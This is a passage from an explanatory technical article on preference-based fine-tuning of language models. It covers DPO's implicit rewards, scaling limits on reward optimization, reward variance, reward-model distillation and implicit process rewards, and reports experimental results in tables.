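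Among models of the same size, neither implicit reward accuracy nor training loss was clearly related to the win rate. Developers can't rely on either number to decide when to stop training, so they need to evaluate the policy's answers during training.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the loss on a fixed set of pairs doesn't determine the probability of other answers, as in the earlier example where annotators compared only A and B. In a toy problem with one preference between two sequences of actions, DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. An explicit reward model might overrate such sequences, but offline DPO doesn't score them at all. If an explicit reward model labels new answers for further rounds of DPO, those answers do get scored. This improved win rates in the summary experiments by Swamy and colleagues.

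### How much optimization can the data support?

More comparisons should let developers optimize further before quality falls, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. Developers collect M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K. The policy's average gain in true reward can then be at most

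```
s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. When K is small, the distance the policy can move limits the gain. When K is large, the number of comparisons does. Because of the logarithm, doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra KL divergence.

The bound covers every way of learning from the comparisons, including DPO. But it assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest, whereas real models generalize to new answers. The best policy's quality also levels off in this analysis when the data run out, so the bound explains why gains stop but not why quality falls.

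To test the prediction, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The researchers selected answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

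### Same order, different spread

An accurate reward can also be a poor training signal if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Reinforcement learning makes answers that score above the policy's average more likely and those below it less likely. When the scores are nearly equal, each training step has little effect, even if the reward ranks the answers perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure how far apart the scores are with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt.

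Suppose a policy writes a fair answer 60% of the time, an excellent one 39.9%, and gibberish 0.1%. Two reward models rank the answers in the same order and use the same range of scores.

| | Excellent | Fair | Gibberish | Reward variance | Chance of the excellent answer after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Narrow spread | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.006 | 41% |

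Here the policy has one adjustable logit per answer, and there is no KL penalty. A training step changes each logit by the answer's probability times its score minus the average score. For the excellent answer, the change is 0.399 × (1 − 0.398) = 0.24 with the first reward model and 0.399 × (1 − 0.938) = 0.025 with the second.

The narrow spread matters less for methods that use only the order of the scores. Best-of-n picks the same answers with either reward model, and DPO would get the same labels from both. Multiplying every score by ten would strengthen the signal for reinforcement learning, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, and this bound grows as reward variance shrinks. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large.

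Their main experiment trained Pythia 2.8B with reinforcement learning, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback answers and answers from the starting policy. They also compressed the differences between true reward scores without changing how the answers ranked.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
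|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. The reward's variance therefore affects how fast the policy improves, and its accuracy affects how long the improvement lasts.

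After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the researchers included a reward they had made both perfectly accurate and slow. These correlations also come from only a handful of rewards.

A reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. When the researchers trained several language models with published reward models, the best reward model differed across language models. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy, but it was too inaccurate for increases in its scores to produce the largest gains in true reward. Accuracy benchmarks alone are therefore not enough to choose a reward for training, whether explicit or implicit.

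### Fitting DPO to an explicit reward

Developers can also use an explicit reward model without reinforcement learning. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy so that its implicit reward differences match the explicit ones:

```
loss = ( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] − [ r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) ] )²
```

In the sky example, the explicit scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the loss is zero when the implicit reward margin is 1. This target is finite like IPO's, but it depends on the reward model's scores. The pairs need no preference labels, and developers can compute all the scores before training the policy.

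The finite target guards against an extreme solution that DPO allows. Azar and colleagues noted that DPO can drive a rejected answer's probability to zero whatever the value of beta. Fisch and colleagues add that, if the pairs share no answers and the policy can adjust each answer separately, the loss can approach its minimum this way even if the chosen answers keep only a tiny probability. A policy could give the scattering answer a probability of one in a trillion, give the sea answer zero, and put nearly all the rest on text outside the dataset.

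In an analysis of a policy that chooses words without regard to their order, DPO can move probability from the chosen answer to text that just repeats one word. This can happen when the chosen and rejected answers are similar, and the repeated word is the one whose count differs most between them.

Distillation stops the margin from growing forever, but the loss still depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, so halving both answers' probabilities leaves it unchanged. The proof that distillation reaches the RLHF solution requires pairs that cover all possible answers, which no real dataset can do. Some versions of the method therefore add a penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the policy makes the reference model's usual answers unlikely. The usual KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over answers from the policy instead.

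One version also guards against errors in any single reward model. It trains several and, for each batch of examples, uses the one whose score differences best match the policy's current implicit rewards.

To test these methods, the researchers had a reward model relabel pairs of Reddit summaries, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In the full relabelled data, clearly longer summaries won 61% of the time. When longer summaries won half the time or less in the training set, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO on the original reward, and distillation from several reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model did best.

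The distilled reward models learned from the same biased pairs as DPO, so the gain didn't come from extra preference data. The version with several reward models had an added advantage, because the researchers deliberately trained each model on data with a different length bias. When they used checkpoints from a single training run, they saw no gain. The method may therefore require developers to know in advance which bias to guard against.

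On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no artificial bias added, the improvement over DPO was small. The version with several reward models won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 64.2%. When the two were compared directly, the version with several reward models won 49.7% and DPO won 46.9%.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The implicit reward's most distinctive use is scoring partial answers. In a long mathematics solution, a label for the final result doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward scores each step, but training an ordinary process reward model requires labels for the steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this by adding up the implicit reward only as far as the current token:

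```
score of the first t tokens = β × log( π(first t tokens) / π_ref(first t tokens) )

 = β × log( average of exp( r̂(finished answer) / β ) )
   over the ways the reference model would finish the answer
```

The second line follows because exp(r̂/β) is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Averaging over the reference model's continuations cancels the reference model's probabilities for the rest of the answer, leaving the policy's probabilities, which add up to 1 over all possible continuations. The reward for a step is the change in this score over the step.

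Suppose the reference model would finish a partial solution correctly half the time, and the implicit reward is 0 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. The ordinary average is −0.5. The partial solution's score is −0.49 with a beta of 10, −0.38 with a beta of 1, and −0.03 with a beta of 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used. A small beta therefore makes the score depend mostly on the best continuations.

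The equation holds for any two language models that give the relevant answers nonzero probability, even if neither can do mathematics. It guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the implicit rewards of finished answers, but those rewards may be wrong.

Training doesn't require preference pairs either. Yuan and colleagues generated eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and checked the final answers. They treated σ(r̂) as the predicted probability that a solution was correct and fit it to the right-or-wrong labels. They compared this method with one that labels each step by generating many continuations from it, which takes about 39 times as much computation. The implicit process rewards were better at choosing among solutions to MATH benchmark problems, and adding step labels to their training didn't improve them further.

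PRIME, a 2025 method, uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover it, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and a program labels each answer as correct or incorrect. PRIME uses these labels to update the implicit reward model, then trains the policy on both the labels and the model's token rewards. The reward model can therefore keep up with the changing policy without new human labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, using pairs of action sequences to learn a reward for each action.

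### What prefix-value learning changed

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that training fits only the total reward for a finished answer, but the method then treats the parts of that total as judgements of individual steps. The same total can be split among the steps in many ways, and some of these splits may reward formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

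Their alternative trains the score at every prefix, meaning the answer up to a given token. It divides each partial score by the number of tokens so far and trains the result to predict whether the finished answer is correct. This doesn't assume that every step in a correct solution is right. If half the solutions with the same beginning succeed and half fail, training moves the score for that beginning towards the middle.

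This example uses a correct solution with three steps of one token each and leaves out the margin that the method adds to separate correct from incorrect answers.

| Rewards for the three steps | Total | Loss on the total | Average loss over the prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The original loss is the same for both divisions, while the new one is lower when the score after the first step already predicts success. With many solutions, the scores should therefore reflect how promising each beginning is.

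The researchers tested prefix values on ProcessBench, where a model has to locate errors in mathematical reasoning. With Qwen3 0.6B, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 25.4 with the earlier implicit process reward to 39.1. With Qwen3 8B, it rose from 42.2 to 45.6. The solutions in ProcessBench had a different format from those in training, so the earlier method's lower scores fit the evidence that implicit rewards generalize poorly. The methods were much closer on finished solutions from the policy they had trained on. With Qwen3 8B, prefix values picked the best solution 46.8% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the earlier method.

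They then used the rewards to train policies. The baseline was GRPO with only a check of the final result as its reward. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward in addition to the final result | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
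| None | 14.5% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 14.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| PRIME | 15.2% | 34.4% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| Prefix values | 16.3% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Prefix values, including tokens not chosen | 16.7% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 10.3% |

In the last row, training also scores likely alternatives to the chosen token, which doesn't require generating more answers.

DPO's implicit reward and PRIME each lowered accuracy for two of the four models compared with no step rewards. Prefix values helped all four, but the gain for the Llama models was at most 0.6 percentage points. Better error detection doesn't necessarily improve the policy by as much. This supports the argument in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that researchers should judge process rewards by their effect on training. The prefix-value method also averages over tokens and adds a margin, so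 training on every prefix may not account for the whole gain.

### Where developers use each method

Some developers still use DPO, sometimes with a likelihood term or length normalization, as their reports on TeleChat and Olmo 3 (2025) and Limite 1B (2026) show. All three models are open, so these reports don't establish what companies with closed models do.

Gao, Chen and colleagues describe a growing use of reinforcement learning with automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and programming. A program that checks the final number needs no preference pairs, but it can't judge which of two correct explanations is clearer. Explicit reward models can still score new answers on such tasks. In research, they also label pairs for DPO and stand in for human judges, as the 70-billion-parameter model did for Aouad and colleagues.
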